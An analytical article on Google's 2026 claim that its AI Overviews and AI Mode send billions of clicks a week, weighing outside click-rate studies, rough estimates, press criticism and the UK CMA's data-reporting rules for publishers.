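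The researchers also asked people how satisfied they were with Google and how easily they found information. Those with and without AI Overviews gave nearly identical answers. The AI Mode group rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale, so the survey could detect a large difference. Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert that people might forget a small gain in convenience by the end of two weeks.

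#### One site is not the web

An average across websites can hide large differences between them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in languages that AI Overviews had presumably not yet affected. They found that AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia's traffic, and contrasted this with other research that found a positive effect on Reddit. They suggest that Reddit gains because AI Overviews often link to it even when it isn't among the top ordinary results. Wikipedia usually ranks near the top already, so it has more clicks to lose.

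### How many searches end without a click

SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) put zero-click searches at 68.01% of US Google searches between January and April 2026, up from 60.45% in 2024. These figures include zero-click searches whether or not AI was involved. SparkToro, which sells audience research software, is the company of Rand Fishkin, a longtime Google critic who is publishing a book on how to market without clicks.

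The 68% zero-click figure combines the 39% of searches that ended with no further action and the 29% that led to another query, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows*. Google objected to Fishkin's zero-click figures in 2021 partly because people often refine a search before they click. That objection still applies to more than two-fifths of his zero-click searches in 2026, but not to those that ended with no further action. Some of the people who stopped there will have found what they wanted without needing a website.

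About 66% of the clicks went to independent websites (what SparkToro calls the open web), 27% to Google's own services such as YouTube and Maps, and 6% to ads. Search Engine Journal reported 232 open-web clicks per 1,000 searches, compared with 360 in 2024. Search Engine Roundtable had earlier reported 276 from the same study. Both figures are higher than 211, which is 66% of the 320 searches per 1,000 that led to a click, but some searches may have produced more than one click.

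The increase since 2024 is uncertain because SparkToro changed its data supplier. Its 2024 figures came from Datos, owned by Semrush, and its 2026 figures from Similarweb. Fishkin himself calls the comparison "a bit of apples and oranges". The suppliers' 2026 figures also differ. Search Engine Journal reported that a study using Datos data for June 2026 found that 40% of US searches sent a click to the open web, compared with the roughly 23% SparkToro found using Similarweb. Dombrowski (2026), in *What 13 Billion Google Searches Reveal About Zero-Click Behavior*, also used Datos and put zero-click searches at nearly half. Different mixes of phones and computers and different definitions of a click may explain some of the gap, but its size makes it hard to trust an eight-point change measured across two suppliers.

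Fishkin attributes most of the recent increase to AI Overviews. Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* noted that his study doesn't isolate their effect, and his own figures suggest they can't be the whole cause. He puts AI Overviews on just over 20% of searches and, citing Ahrefs, says they reduce click-through rates by nearly 60%. Together, these would lower clicks across all searches by about 12%, or less if AI Overviews appear mainly on searches that already drew few clicks. But the share of searches with a click fell by 22.9%.

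That calculation depends on how often AI Overviews appear, and researchers disagree about this too:

| Source | Period | What they counted | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush, cited by Whole Whale | March 2025 | Queries in Datos data | 13% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | Searches by 900 US adults | 18% |
| SparkToro | Early 2026 | All searches, citing outside data | Over 20% |
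| Seer Interactive | Early 2026 | Clients' informational queries | 36% |
| Agarwal and Sen, reported by PPC Land | January–February 2026 | Desktop searches in the experiment | 41% |

Google expanded AI Overviews during this period, which explains some of the increase. The rest probably comes from differences in what each source counted. The people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment made mostly informational searches, and Google tried to show AI Overviews on 53% of those but on only 6% of searches by people who wanted to buy something. A group that made more shopping searches would have seen fewer AI Overviews.

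### Why these studies can't give a worldwide total

Most of these researchers measured click rates, or how AI Overviews affect them, rather than the number of clicks that AI features send. Agarwal and Sen's 39.8% figure therefore neither supports nor contradicts a worldwide count of billions of clicks a week.

Ahrefs and Seer had more data, but they relied on Search Console, which did not yet separate AI clicks from ordinary ones. SparkToro counted clicks on all kinds of links in the United States. Almost none of the research covered AI Mode, which accounted for only 0.34% of searches in SparkToro's data.

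Pew's researchers counted clicks on links inside AI Overviews, as did Agarwal and Sen, but their results differ widely. Pew found about 1 click per 100 visits to pages with an AI Overview. Agarwal and Sen found that such links received about 8% of all clicks, which is about 3 clicks per 100 searches with an AI Overview if "all clicks" means those made on such searches, or about 10 if it means clicks on every search. Estimates of the worldwide total based on these samples would differ at least threefold, and would still require guessing how many AI Overviews Google shows and how often people outside the United States click on links in them.

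## The statement of 17 July 2026 and what its number can mean

Fox made his claim on LinkedIn on 17 July and repeated it on X later that day. If his figures are accurate, AI features could account for anywhere from about 3% to 64% of all clicks from Search. Outside data make the lower part of that range more likely, but they can't show whether websites get more clicks than they did before AI features.

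### What Fox wrote

Fox runs the Google division responsible for Search, ads, Maps and shopping. Rijo (2026) observes in *Explaining Nick Fox* that Fox's statements about Search usually become the company's position.

On LinkedIn, Fox answered two worries about AI. The first, according to PinMeTo's *Google says AI Search sends billions of clicks weekly*, was that chatbots would make search engines obsolete. Fox replied that people "use Google Search more than ever". Google's later results support him on this, as Pichai said in October that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*), but people can search more without visiting more websites.

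The second worry was that people would stop clicking through to websites. Fox responded by repeating Google's old claim that Search sends "billions of clicks to the web every day", and added that the AI features alone now sent "billions of clicks to websites every week". Pixel Envy's *Google Says It Still Sends ‘Billions of Clicks’ to Websites*, which quotes the passage at length, attributed the timing to a request for comment from the New York Times.

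Fox said Google "continues" to send billions of clicks a day, which doesn't rule out a fall. He said it is "now" sending billions a week through AI features, which suggests that this number used to be lower. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that he did not say Google was sending websites more clicks than before.

On X, Fox wrote mainly about links. He said that one of his "personal gripes" was not being able to find a link easily when he wanted to explore something further, and that Google had been making its links easier to click. He mentioned Preferred Sources and the option for readers to connect their subscriptions, and promised more. He repeated the weekly figure but, going by PPC Land's account, not the daily one, so his readers there had nothing to compare it with. Reid reshared his statement and praised the AI features for helping people find creators and publishers, but she added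 no number.

Pichai (2026) repeated the weekly figure to investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* on 22 July, again without an exact count. In the same sentence he said that AI Mode was driving "an incremental increase in Search queries overall", meaning searches people would not otherwise have made. He said that Google was sending clicks, but not that those clicks were incremental.

### What he left undefined

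Fox gave no exact count and no dates. "Every week" could describe an average or the lowest week in some unspecified period. July was also an unusual month. Pichai told investors that Search usage had reached an all-time high during the football World Cup, which was in its last days when Fox posted.

He also did not say which countries the figure covers, though it is presumably worldwide, or how many of the clicks come from AI Overviews and how many from AI Mode. The two are becoming harder to count separately because Google has joined them into what Pichai called "one seamless Search experience". If someone reads an AI Overview, asks a follow-up question in AI Mode and then clicks a link, the click could reasonably be counted under either.

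The figure may include clicks from people who hadn't searched for anything. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* lists AI Overviews in Discover among the company's "generative AI Search features". Discover is a feed of recommended articles, shown mostly on phones, that people see without searching.

It is also unclear which links count. Google has put its Top Stories news block inside some AI Overviews. If clicks on those articles count as AI clicks, Google can increase its AI total by moving the block into an Overview, even if the same people read the same articles. Google also shows ads within AI answers, and the total may include clicks on them, since Fox wrote "clicks", while Reid had used the term "organic clicks" when she called the total stable in 2025.

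He also didn't say whether "websites" includes YouTube and Google's other services, which could make a large difference. In SparkToro's US data, as Search Engine Roundtable reported it, adding clicks on ads and Google's own services makes the total about 50% larger than open-web clicks alone.

### What share of clicks could come from AI

If AI features send W clicks a week and all of Search sends D clicks a day, the AI share of clicks is W/(7D). This assumes that Google counts the same kinds of click in both figures and that the daily figure includes the AI clicks.

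"Billions" normally means at least 2 billion. Google would probably have used a more impressive phrase for 10 billion or more, so 2 to 9 billion is a reasonable range for each figure. The AI share then ranges from about 3% (2/63, if W is 2 billion and D is 9 billion) to about 64% (9/14, if W is 9 billion and D is 2 billion). Fox's two figures are consistent with AI features being either a minor source of visits to websites or the main one.

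The change from days to weeks also makes the AI figure look larger. Two billion clicks a week is about 286 million a day. For any weekly total below 7 billion, Fox could have written "hundreds of millions of clicks a day", which readers could have compared directly with the "billions" a day from Search as a whole.

Outside data can narrow the range for D. In March 2025 Google said that people made more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 96 billion a week. In the US data from SparkToro and Datos, every 1,000 searches produced about 230 to 400 clicks to the open web. If these rates held worldwide, Search would send websites about 22 to 38 billion clicks a week, or roughly 3 to 5.5 billion a day.

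Google's old daily claim therefore looks plausible. The true number of clicks could be lower, because SparkToro left out searches in Google's mobile app, where it thinks people click even less, according to Search Engine Land. It could also be higher, because "more than 5 trillion" is a minimum and people have been searching more since. If all of Search sends 22 to 38 billion clicks a week, an AI total of 2 to 9 billion would be roughly 5% to 40% of them.

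### A rough estimate of the AI clicks

A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of the number of AI clicks. It multiplies the number of searches by the share that show an AI Overview and by the rate at which people click the links inside it. This estimate is not a published finding, and it leaves out AI Mode at first.

Using the older inputs, about 19 billion of the 96 billion weekly searches (20%) would show an AI Overview. If people clicked a link inside about 1 in 100 of those, the rate Pew found, they would make about 0.2 billion AI clicks a week. That is a tenth of 2 billion, the smallest number Fox could have meant. To reach 2 billion, people would have to click a link in about 10% of AI Overviews.

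The newer inputs narrow the gap considerably. In July 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* reported that AI Overviews appeared on about 43% of searches in Similarweb's data and 48% in Semrush's. The number of searches may also be higher. In 2025, Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* reported Fishkin's estimate of 5.9 trillion a year, or about 113 billion a week.

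The click rate is the weakest input. Agarwal and Sen's more recent result could mean either 3 or 10 clicks per 100 searches with an AI Overview. The table shows the weekly total for each rate.

| Searches a week | Share with an AI Overview | AI clicks at 1 per 100 | At 3 per 100 | At 10 per 100 | Clicks per 100 needed for 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 billion | 20% | 0.2 billion | 0.6 billion | 1.9 billion | 10.4 |
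| 96 billion | 43% | 0.4 billion | 1.2 billion | 4.1 billion | 4.8 |
| 113 billion | 48% | 0.5 billion | 1.6 billion | 5.4 billion | 3.7 |

At Pew's rate, even the largest number of searches gives only about a quarter of 2 billion clicks. The newer inputs give a total fairly close to 2 billion at 3 clicks per 100 searches, and well above it at 10 per 100.

Google's user numbers also help to judge whether 2 billion clicks a week is plausible. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) reports Google's total for June. Spread over 2.5 billion people, 2 billion clicks a week is about four clicks per person every five weeks. That doesn't seem like much, since with the newer inputs the average user would see an AI Overview about 16 to 22 times a week. Nine billion clicks would require between three and four a week from each user, which is harder to believe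 given how rarely people clicked in the studies.

### Why a low estimate doesn't refute Google

The most obvious omission is AI Mode, which had over a billion monthly users by July. If each of them started two conversations a week, there would be about 2 billion conversations. TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026* cites a Semrush finding that 92–94% of AI Mode sessions end without a click to an outside website. If the other 6–8% each led to one click, AI Mode would add only about 120 to 160 million clicks a week.

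Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group made 36 clicks per 100 conversations. At that rate, the same 2 billion conversations would produce about 0.7 billion clicks. That rate is probably too high for ordinary users, who can choose when to use AI Mode, but it would raise the table's estimate from 1.6 billion to more than 2 billion.

The figure of two conversations a week is a guess, and the data on AI Mode don't agree well enough to improve on it. Similarweb counted 279 million visits to AI Mode in May 2026, up from 126 million in June 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026). A billion monthly users would make at least a billion visits a month, so Similarweb must be counting something narrower than Google is, perhaps because it misses people who use AI Mode in Google's app.

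Growth in the number of searches would also raise the estimate, but it can't close the whole gap at Pew's click rate, because there would have to be nearly four times as many searches as Fishkin estimated. Gadget Hacks noted that Google didn't specify in its earnings remarks whether follow-up questions in AI Mode count as separate queries. If they do, some of the growth could come from people splitting what was once a single search into several.

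Google's redesigned links could matter more, because both studies of click rates predate the changes of May 2026. To reach 2 billion clicks a week, the rate would have to rise from 3 clicks per 100 by about a quarter at the highest search volume in the table, or by about 60% at the middle one. A redesign could plausibly do that, but Google published no figures showing whether it did.

Differences in what was counted could also explain some of the gap. Pew checked only the first three links in each AI Overview, so it missed some clicks that Google probably counts. If Fox's total includes clicks from Discover or on news articles placed inside AI answers, neither study was designed to measure those clicks.

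Both click rates come from the United States, and Agarwal and Sen's comes only from desktop computers. People elsewhere may click more or less often, and the share of searches with an AI Overview may also differ between countries. Similarweb's figure for that share, nearly four in ten, is for US searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. If Google shows AI Overviews on a smaller share of searches in the rest of the world, the estimates in the table are too high.

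Most of these corrections would raise the estimate, so a weekly total of 2 billion or a little more is believable. A total near 9 billion is much less believable because, without clicks from AI Mode, it would require 16 to 22 clicks per 100 AI Overviews, well above even the generous reading of Agarwal and Sen's result. If the true number is between 2 and 5 billion, and Search as a whole sends 22 to 38 billion clicks a week, AI features account for between 5% and 23% of those clicks.

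*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports on a website that opted out of Google's AI features to see how many clicks it would lose. The site estimated that those features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. That is near the top of the range, but a single site could easily be far from the average.

### How AI clicks can rise while total clicks fall

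Even an exact count of AI clicks would not show whether websites were gaining or losing visits. The following example uses invented numbers close to the outside estimates.

Suppose 100 searches lead to 30 clicks without an AI Overview and 18 with one, a 40% reduction, which is about what Agarwal and Sen measured. Of those 18 clicks, 14 are on ordinary results and 4 are on links in the AI Overview. Suppose also that over a year, the number of searches grows by 10% and Google raises the share with an AI Overview from 20% to 50%.

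| Billions a week | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All searches | 100 | 110 |
| Searches with an AI Overview | 20 | 55 |
| Clicks from searches without an AI Overview | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary clicks from searches with an AI Overview | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| AI clicks | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| All clicks | 27.6 | 26.4 |

AI clicks almost triple, while websites lose 1.2 billion clicks a week, or about 4% of the total. In the second year, Google could truthfully say everything Fox said in July. People search more than ever. Search still sends billions of clicks a day, about 3.8 billion, down from 3.9 billion the year before. And for the first time, AI features send billions of clicks a week.

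The result depends on how fast the number of searches grows. In the example, clicks per 100 searches fall from 27.6 to 24, so searches would have to grow by 15% to keep total clicks steady. If searches grew by 20% instead of 10%, websites would get 28.8 billion clicks a week, more than in the first year, and Fox's statement would be just as true. Search Engine Journal made the same point about SparkToro's data, which show clicks per search falling but can't show what happened to the total.

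A fall in clicks from one year to the next also doesn't measure the effect of AI Overviews. If people would have made all 110 billion searches without AI Overviews, websites would have received 33 billion clicks a week in the second year, so AI Overviews would have reduced clicks by 6.6 billion. If the extra 10 billion searches happened only because of AI Overviews, websites would have received 30 billion clicks without them, and the reduction would be 3.6 billion. Google may have the data to distinguish these cases. According to Rijo, Fox said in April 2026 that Google had tested both AI Overviews and AI Mode on 0.1%, 1% and 5% of users before releasing them. Comparing those users with everyone else would show how the features changed searches and clicks, at least during the tests.

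AI clicks can also rise without any change in total clicks. Someone who types the name of their bank into Google usually wants the bank's website and will click whichever link gets them there. If Google puts an AI Overview with a link to the bank at the top, they may click that link instead of the ordinary result, which adds an AI click but doesn't bring the bank an extra visitor.

Google has since shown many more AI Overviews on searches of this kind. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reported that, for most of September, they appeared on about 27% of the brand searches the company tracks. The share then jumped to 90.5% on 27 September and stayed above 80%. This happened too late to affect the July figure. But if Google announces a higher number of AI clicks, some of the increase may come from people who were already trying to reach the websites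 they clicked on.

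## Search Engine Journal's criticism and how well it holds

Matt Southern, a senior news writer at Search Engine Journal, criticised Fox's figure in two articles in July 2026. He argued that nobody outside Google could check it, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its income from Search far more precisely than the clicks it sends to websites. He was right on both points, but US law explains much of the difference in precision, and the click reports he wanted for site owners could not have confirmed a worldwide total.

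### A number with nothing to compare it to

On 18 July, the day after Fox's posts, Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google had given no baseline, denominator or method for his weekly figure for AI features or his daily figure for all of Search. Google had not provided an earlier figure for comparison, the number of searches or AI answers that produced the clicks, or an explanation of which clicks it counted.

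With a baseline and a denominator, readers could have seen whether AI clicks were growing, and whether this was because people clicked more often or because Google showed more AI answers. Fox prefaced the daily figure with "as we've shared before", but not the weekly one, and Southern found no earlier click figure specific to AI features.

Southern also complained that site owners had no click data of their own. At the time, Google was giving its new AI reports to only some of them, and the reports covered impressions but not clicks. Google said it would add more measurements but didn't say which or when.

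Southern's complaint that the reports gave owners no click number to check against Fox's was fair. But even with one, an owner could not have checked Fox's total, because it covers every website Google links to. The site Southern reported on in November left Google's AI features to see how many clicks it would lose, and clicks on its ordinary listings may have risen. That result is useful to the site's owner but reveals very little about other sites' traffic.

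Websites differ too much for a few of them to represent the rest. In May, Search Engine Journal cited data from Chartbeat, a company that measures publishers' audiences, showing that the number of readers arriving from search engines fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. Click reports from large publishers alone would therefore show a much smaller decline than reports from small ones. Reports from publishers of every size would still leave out most websites, which don't belong to publishers.

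### Revenue to the million, clicks to the nearest "billions"

A week after the first article, Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Q2* (2026) compared Google's statements about clicks with Alphabet's results for April to June. Revenue from "Google Search & other" had risen 17% from a year earlier to $63.27 billion. Southern listed the growth rate for each quarter since the start of 2025: 10%, 12%, 15%, 17%, 19% and 17%. Growth had therefore slowed after four quarters of acceleration, and anyone can check these percentages against Alphabet's accounts.

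Google's statements about websites allowed no such check. Southern sorted them into three kinds:

- **Usage:** Pichai said in April that searches were at an all-time high, and Fox said in July that usage had set a record during a World Cup match. Neither gave a count, and more searches need not mean more clicks to websites.
- **Volume:** Fox gave his two figures in "billions", one per day and the other per week, which leaves the AI share of clicks almost completely open.
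- **Quality:** Reid said that AI Overviews mainly remove bounce clicks and that Google was sending slightly more quality clicks than a year earlier. She published no measurements for either period.

Southern wrote that Google's claims about traffic to websites came from blog posts, interviews and social media rather than its earnings reports. That was no longer quite true, because Pichai had repeated the weekly figure in his prepared remarks to investors three days earlier.

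Disclosure law also explains the contrast. US law requires listed companies to publish revenue every quarter and executives to certify the accounts. No equivalent rule covers clicks on unpaid links, which earn Google nothing directly. Southern accurately described the gap as one between "two different disclosure standards within the same company", but most large companies would show a similar gap between what they must report and what they choose to say.

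Southern's comparison also makes Alphabet's reporting look more detailed than it is. The quarterly filing by Alphabet (2026) counts revenue from Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store under "Google Search & other", and its revenue table has no separate line for AI Overviews or AI Mode. PPC Land (2026) reported that on the earnings call, chief business officer Philipp Schindler described income from searches with AI Overviews as encouraging, but its account of his remarks gives no amount. Investors therefore lack a figure for how much money the AI features make, much as publishers lack one for how many clicks the features send.

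Another part of the filing supports Southern's case better than the revenue figures do. Alphabet also reports changes in "paid clicks", which include clicks on ads in Search and on Google's other services. It defines the term and warns that it sometimes changes how it counts them. It publishes the percentage change in paid clicks but not the number. In the second quarter of 2026, paid clicks were up 13% from a year earlier and the average price per click was up 3%. Together these imply revenue growth of about 16% (1.13 × 1.03 = 1.16), close to the reported 17%, so readers can at least check that the figures are consistent.

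Google could report unpaid clicks in the same way. It could say, for example, that clicks to websites had fallen by 2% in a year while clicks from AI features had risen by 40%, and define both kinds of clicks. Publishers would learn more from this than from "billions", and Google wouldn't have to reveal the number of clicks or anything about a particular site. Reid came close in August 2025, when she called total organic clicks "relatively stable" but didn't give a percentage.

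Fox knows the value of click rates from his own career. Rijo notes that Fox helped build Google's system for judging ad quality, best known for a score from 1 to 10 that depends heavily on how often people click. Fox now runs Search and says he looks most at the number of searches. That is a reasonable way to judge whether people like Google, but it doesn't measure whether they then visit websites.

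### What the outside data could test

Southern then asked whether independent data could supply the missing data. He compared five sources, including Advanced Web Ranking and SE Ranking, which sell software for tracking search rankings. None could reproduce Google's totals.

| Source | What it found | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Seer Interactive | Lower click-through rates on searches with AI Overviews | All clicks from Google |
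| Pew Research Center | Fewer clicks by panel members when an AI summary appeared | Total traffic from Search |
| Advanced Web Ranking | Higher click-through rates for the top five desktop positions, but a lower rate for the top mobile position | The effect of AI Overviews |
| SE Ranking | More visits from Google's Gemini chatbot after the Gemini 3 releases | Clicks from AI features in Search |
| Similarweb | Brands that ChatGPT recommended were 2.5 times more likely to get a visit within a week | Clicks from Google's AI features, or whether the recommendation caused the visit |

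Similarweb's result points to a benefit that a count of AI clicks would miss. Nearly 56% of the visits came through searches for a brand's name. If someone reads about a company in an AI answer and searches for it the next day, the visit will probably count as an ordinary click. The same could happen after an AI Overview, so AI features may bring some websites more visitors than their AI clicks suggest.

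Southern concluded from the five sources that AI answers put downward pressure on clicks in some places but had indirect benefits in others, so it was hard to draw a simple conclusion about losses. This was too cautious, because he left out the best evidence. Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment had measured a 40% fall in organic clicks on searches with AI Overviews, and Search Engine Journal had used it in May to question Reid's explanation about bounce clicks. The experiment can't give a worldwide total either, but it tests one of the quality claims that Southern treated as uncheckable.

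In another respect he was too hard on Google. He quoted Seer's figures from 2025, when click-through rates on searches with AI Overviews had fallen to 0.61%, but left out its April 2026 update, which showed the rate partly recovering over the winter (Seer Interactive, 2026). Two months of recovery don't undo the earlier decline, but he should have mentioned them.

Southern ended by asking Google for clicks and click-through rates in Search Console's AI reports, a published method for its totals, and separate figures for ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Only the method and the separate figures would help outsiders interpret Fox's number. For example, if Google reported that 90% of the AI clicks came from AI Overviews, researchers could compare that part of the total with their own click rates and leave out AI Mode, for which they have much less data.

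### Replies to Fox, and a defence of Google

Several people who replied to Fox on X made the same objection as Southern. One called billions of clicks "a vanity metric without a denominator" and accused Google of seeking congratulations for returning a fraction of the traffic its AI answers absorb, according to PPC Land. Another asked how Google planned to share revenue with the websites whose information it uses. A third, who posts as Fabien SEO, warned that some websites would gradually disappear.

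By publishing a denominator, Google would address only the first of these replies. Even if it published an exact count and every website gained readers, people could still disagree about whether Google should pay for the pages it summarises. The prediction about disappearing websites depends on how the clicks are spread and what each one earns. The replies also came from people who chose to respond, many of whom probably depend on search traffic for their living, so they don't show what website owners in general thought.

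Pixel Envy argued that sending billions of clicks was "just another way of saying Google still has a monopoly" on web searches. The argument has some merit, at least for the daily figure. At 96 billion searches a week, Google would send more than 2 billion clicks a day even if people clicked only 15 times per 100 searches. In SparkToro's US data, the rate was about 23 per 100. If that rate held worldwide, clicks per search could fall by about a third and Google could still claim billions of clicks a day.

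Schwartz went further in Search Engine Roundtable, writing that Google had left clicks out of the AI reports because it didn't want site owners to compare their click-through rates from AI features with those from ordinary results. He may be right, but his only evidence was the omission itself. He also acknowledged that Google had tried to increase clicks by improving its links.

Nate Elliott, an analyst at the market research company Emarketer, said in AdNews' *Google's search advertising shows 'AI is additive'* (2026) that strong growth in search advertising supported Google's claim that AI adds to Search rather than replacing it. The revenue figures are good evidence that chatbots and AI answers had not destroyed Google's search business, but poor evidence about traffic to websites, because Google can earn more from ads while sending fewer people to unpaid links. According to PPC Land,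 AI Overviews greatly reduced clicks on unpaid links in Agarwal and Sen's experiment but left clicks on ads about the same.

Critics can make the opposite mistake with another line of the same accounts, Google's revenue from ads on other companies' websites and apps. That revenue fell by 1% in the second quarter, which PPC Land said pointed in the same direction as the research on falling click rates. Alphabet also reported that people saw 12% fewer of these ads. But that total includes ads in mobile apps, and it depends on how much advertisers spend and on Google's own policies, so it could fall by 12% without any change in the number of people who reach websites through Search.

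### Could the figure still be true?

Google's claim is probably true, at least in the loose sense of 2 billion or more clicks a week. Rough estimates from outside data can reach that level with recent inputs. Pichai also repeated the figure to investors, and US law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything important to them. That makes an invented number unlikely, though the law's protection is limited because a word as vague as "billions" is easy to defend.

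Southern argued that readers had to take Fox's figure on trust and that it was too broad to help anyone run a website. He didn't say the figure was false, and both points hold even if it is exactly right.

Billions of clicks a week would also answer Fox's question of whether AI would stop people clicking through to websites altogether. But few of Google's critics believe it has. Publishers want to know whether they get fewer visitors than they would without AI answers, and Fox offered no comparison.

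### Reasons to keep the details private

Privacy is a good reason not to publish every website's clicks. But it doesn't justify withholding a site's figures from its owner, or refusing to give an exact worldwide total, which would expose no individual site or user.

Google might also want to keep companies building rival AI search engines from learning how often people click in AI Mode, in which countries and after what kinds of questions. This is a much stronger reason to withhold a detailed breakdown than a yearly percentage change, since Alphabet already publishes a yearly change for the clicks that earn it money. Even a good reason for secrecy doesn't give the public grounds to put more weight on Fox's number, because the evidence for it remains unpublished.

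Lawsuits may be another reason for Google's caution. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, is suing Google under US competition law. In a February 2026 court filing, it argued that Google had "shattered the longstanding bargain" between publishers and the search engine, Search Engine Journal reported. Any detailed click figures Google published could be used in a case like this, so Google's lawyers would have good reason to review them first.

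In *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), its June announcement of the impressions reports, Google publicly explained the lack of click data by saying it was still working with website owners to find out what data they needed. That explanation is hard to accept because Search Console had shown clicks for ordinary results for years, and publishers had been asking for the AI equivalent.

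### Should Google have to publish?

In the United Kingdom, Google was already legally required to give publishers some of this data when Fox posted. On 3 June 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) ordered it to provide "clear and detailed metrics" on how people engage with publishers' content in its AI search features. The CMA could do this because it had given Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal label for companies with lasting market power. The CMA's August 2026 summary lists impressions, clicks and click-through rates among the required data, along with information that publishers can use to judge the quality of the visits. Southern had noted in June that Google's reports fell short of the requirements because they covered only impressions, though some of the obligations did not begin until December.

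The case for such a duty depends on Google's power over publishers. A newspaper could leave a small search engine if it disliked the terms, but few can do without Google. Without click data, a publisher also can't tell what it would risk by keeping its pages out of AI answers. It can't get that data elsewhere, because only Google has both the impressions and the clicks.

Some publishers wanted the CMA to go further. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, asked for separate impressions and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the regulator settled for figures that combine them. If a newspaper got 30 clicks from 1,000 impressions in AI Overviews and 10 from 1,000 in AI Mode, it would see only a combined click-through rate of 2%. It would not learn that readers were three times as likely to click in AI Overviews. If Google then moved more of its searches to AI Mode, the combined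 rate would fall and the newspaper couldn't tell why.

Google had argued for lighter rules in its February *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), saying that some of the regulator's proposals, as drafted, would have "disproportionate and detrimental consequences" for users, publishers and Google's ability to innovate in the UK. Reporting clicks does raise problems, because Google has to define a click for features it keeps redesigning, and figures that combine different kinds of links can mislead readers. These problems are better reasons to explain the definitions carefully than to withhold the data.

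The British order is meant to benefit individual publishers, and the duties listed in the CMA's announcement don't include publishing a worldwide total. A law requiring one would be harder to justify, because the total is of little use to a publisher making decisions about its own pages, and a regulator that needs it can ask for it in confidence. The case for expecting Google to explain the number voluntarily is stronger. Fox and Pichai chose to use it in a public argument about whether AI answers harm websites, while regulators and courts were considering the same question, so they could reasonably have been expected to say how Google counted the clicks.

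PPC Land saw no reply from Google to that criticism under Fox's post on X. On 2 November, Search Engine Journal's *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (2026) reported that Google had nothing to announce about further AI search data. On 1 December, Google added clicks and click-through rates to the AI reports for site owners, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (2026). Southern had asked for both in July, along with the method and the separate figures.

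## How AI click reporting reached website owners, June to December 2026

In June 2026 Google began showing website owners how often their links appeared in its AI features. On 1 December, two days before a UK regulator's deadline, it also began showing them how many people clicked those links. The deadline may have prompted the release, though Google gave a different reason.

### Impressions without clicks

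Google launched the generative AI performance report in Search Console on 3 June, starting with some website owners in the UK. It made separate versions for AI features in Search and in Discover. The owner of the lawn-care site could see the site's combined impressions in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and break them down by page, country, device and date. The report didn't include clicks or the queries people typed.

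The same impressions stayed in the main performance report, according to Google's announcement. An owner who added the two reports together would count AI impressions twice.

The new report counts impressions in two ways, according to Google's help page *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. The chart counts them by property, Google's word for a site registered in Search Console, while the table of pages counts them by page. If an AI Overview links to two pages on the lawn-care site, the chart adds one impression and the table adds two, so the table's total can be higher.

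If Google kept these rules when it added clicks, they also affect click-through rates (CTRs). Suppose 1,000 AI Overviews each link to the site's herbicide guide and its mowing guide, and each guide gets 10 clicks. The site's CTR is 2% (20 clicks from 1,000 impressions), but each guide's CTR is 1% (10 clicks from 1,000 impressions). An owner who didn't know the rules might think both guides were doing worse than the site's average.

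In Discover, Google counts by page even in the chart, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)*. Two links to the site in the same list make two impressions, so the example above would give 20 clicks from 2,000 impressions, or 1% for the whole site. The same reader behaviour thus produces half the CTR in Discover that it does in Search, so owners should be careful when comparing the two.

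Many pages exist at more than one address, and Google assigns most of the data to the address it treats as the main version (the canonical URL). The Discover report omits a page from a site's table if the page's main version belongs to another property, so a magazine that republishes a newspaper's article might not find that article in its own table.

The table also stops at 1,000 rows, which is enough for a lawn-care site but not for a newspaper with hundreds of thousands of articles. Google dates the data in Pacific Time, so each day begins at 8 a.m. in London.

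### Opting out

Alongside the report, Google began testing a switch in Search Console that lets owners take their site out of its AI features. Google then stops linking to the site in AI answers and stops using its pages as source material for them ("grounding"). Google warned that these sites would get no traffic or impressions from AI features, and promised not to use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search.

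One switch covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover, so a publisher can't leave one and stay in the others.

Impressions alone were a poor basis for deciding whether to use Google's AI opt-out, since a site with a million AI impressions a month might get 1,000 clicks from them or 50,000. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) names the Daily Mail and the product-review site Trusted Reviews among those publishers. The site that Southern reported on in November opted out without that data, giving up its AI clicks to find out how many it had been getting.

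### What the UK regulator requires

The CMA proposed rules on Google's use of publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June, the day Google launched its report. A single sentence in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires "clear and detailed metrics" covering any content that Google's crawlers collect from a publisher for ordinary search and that Google then uses in its AI search features.

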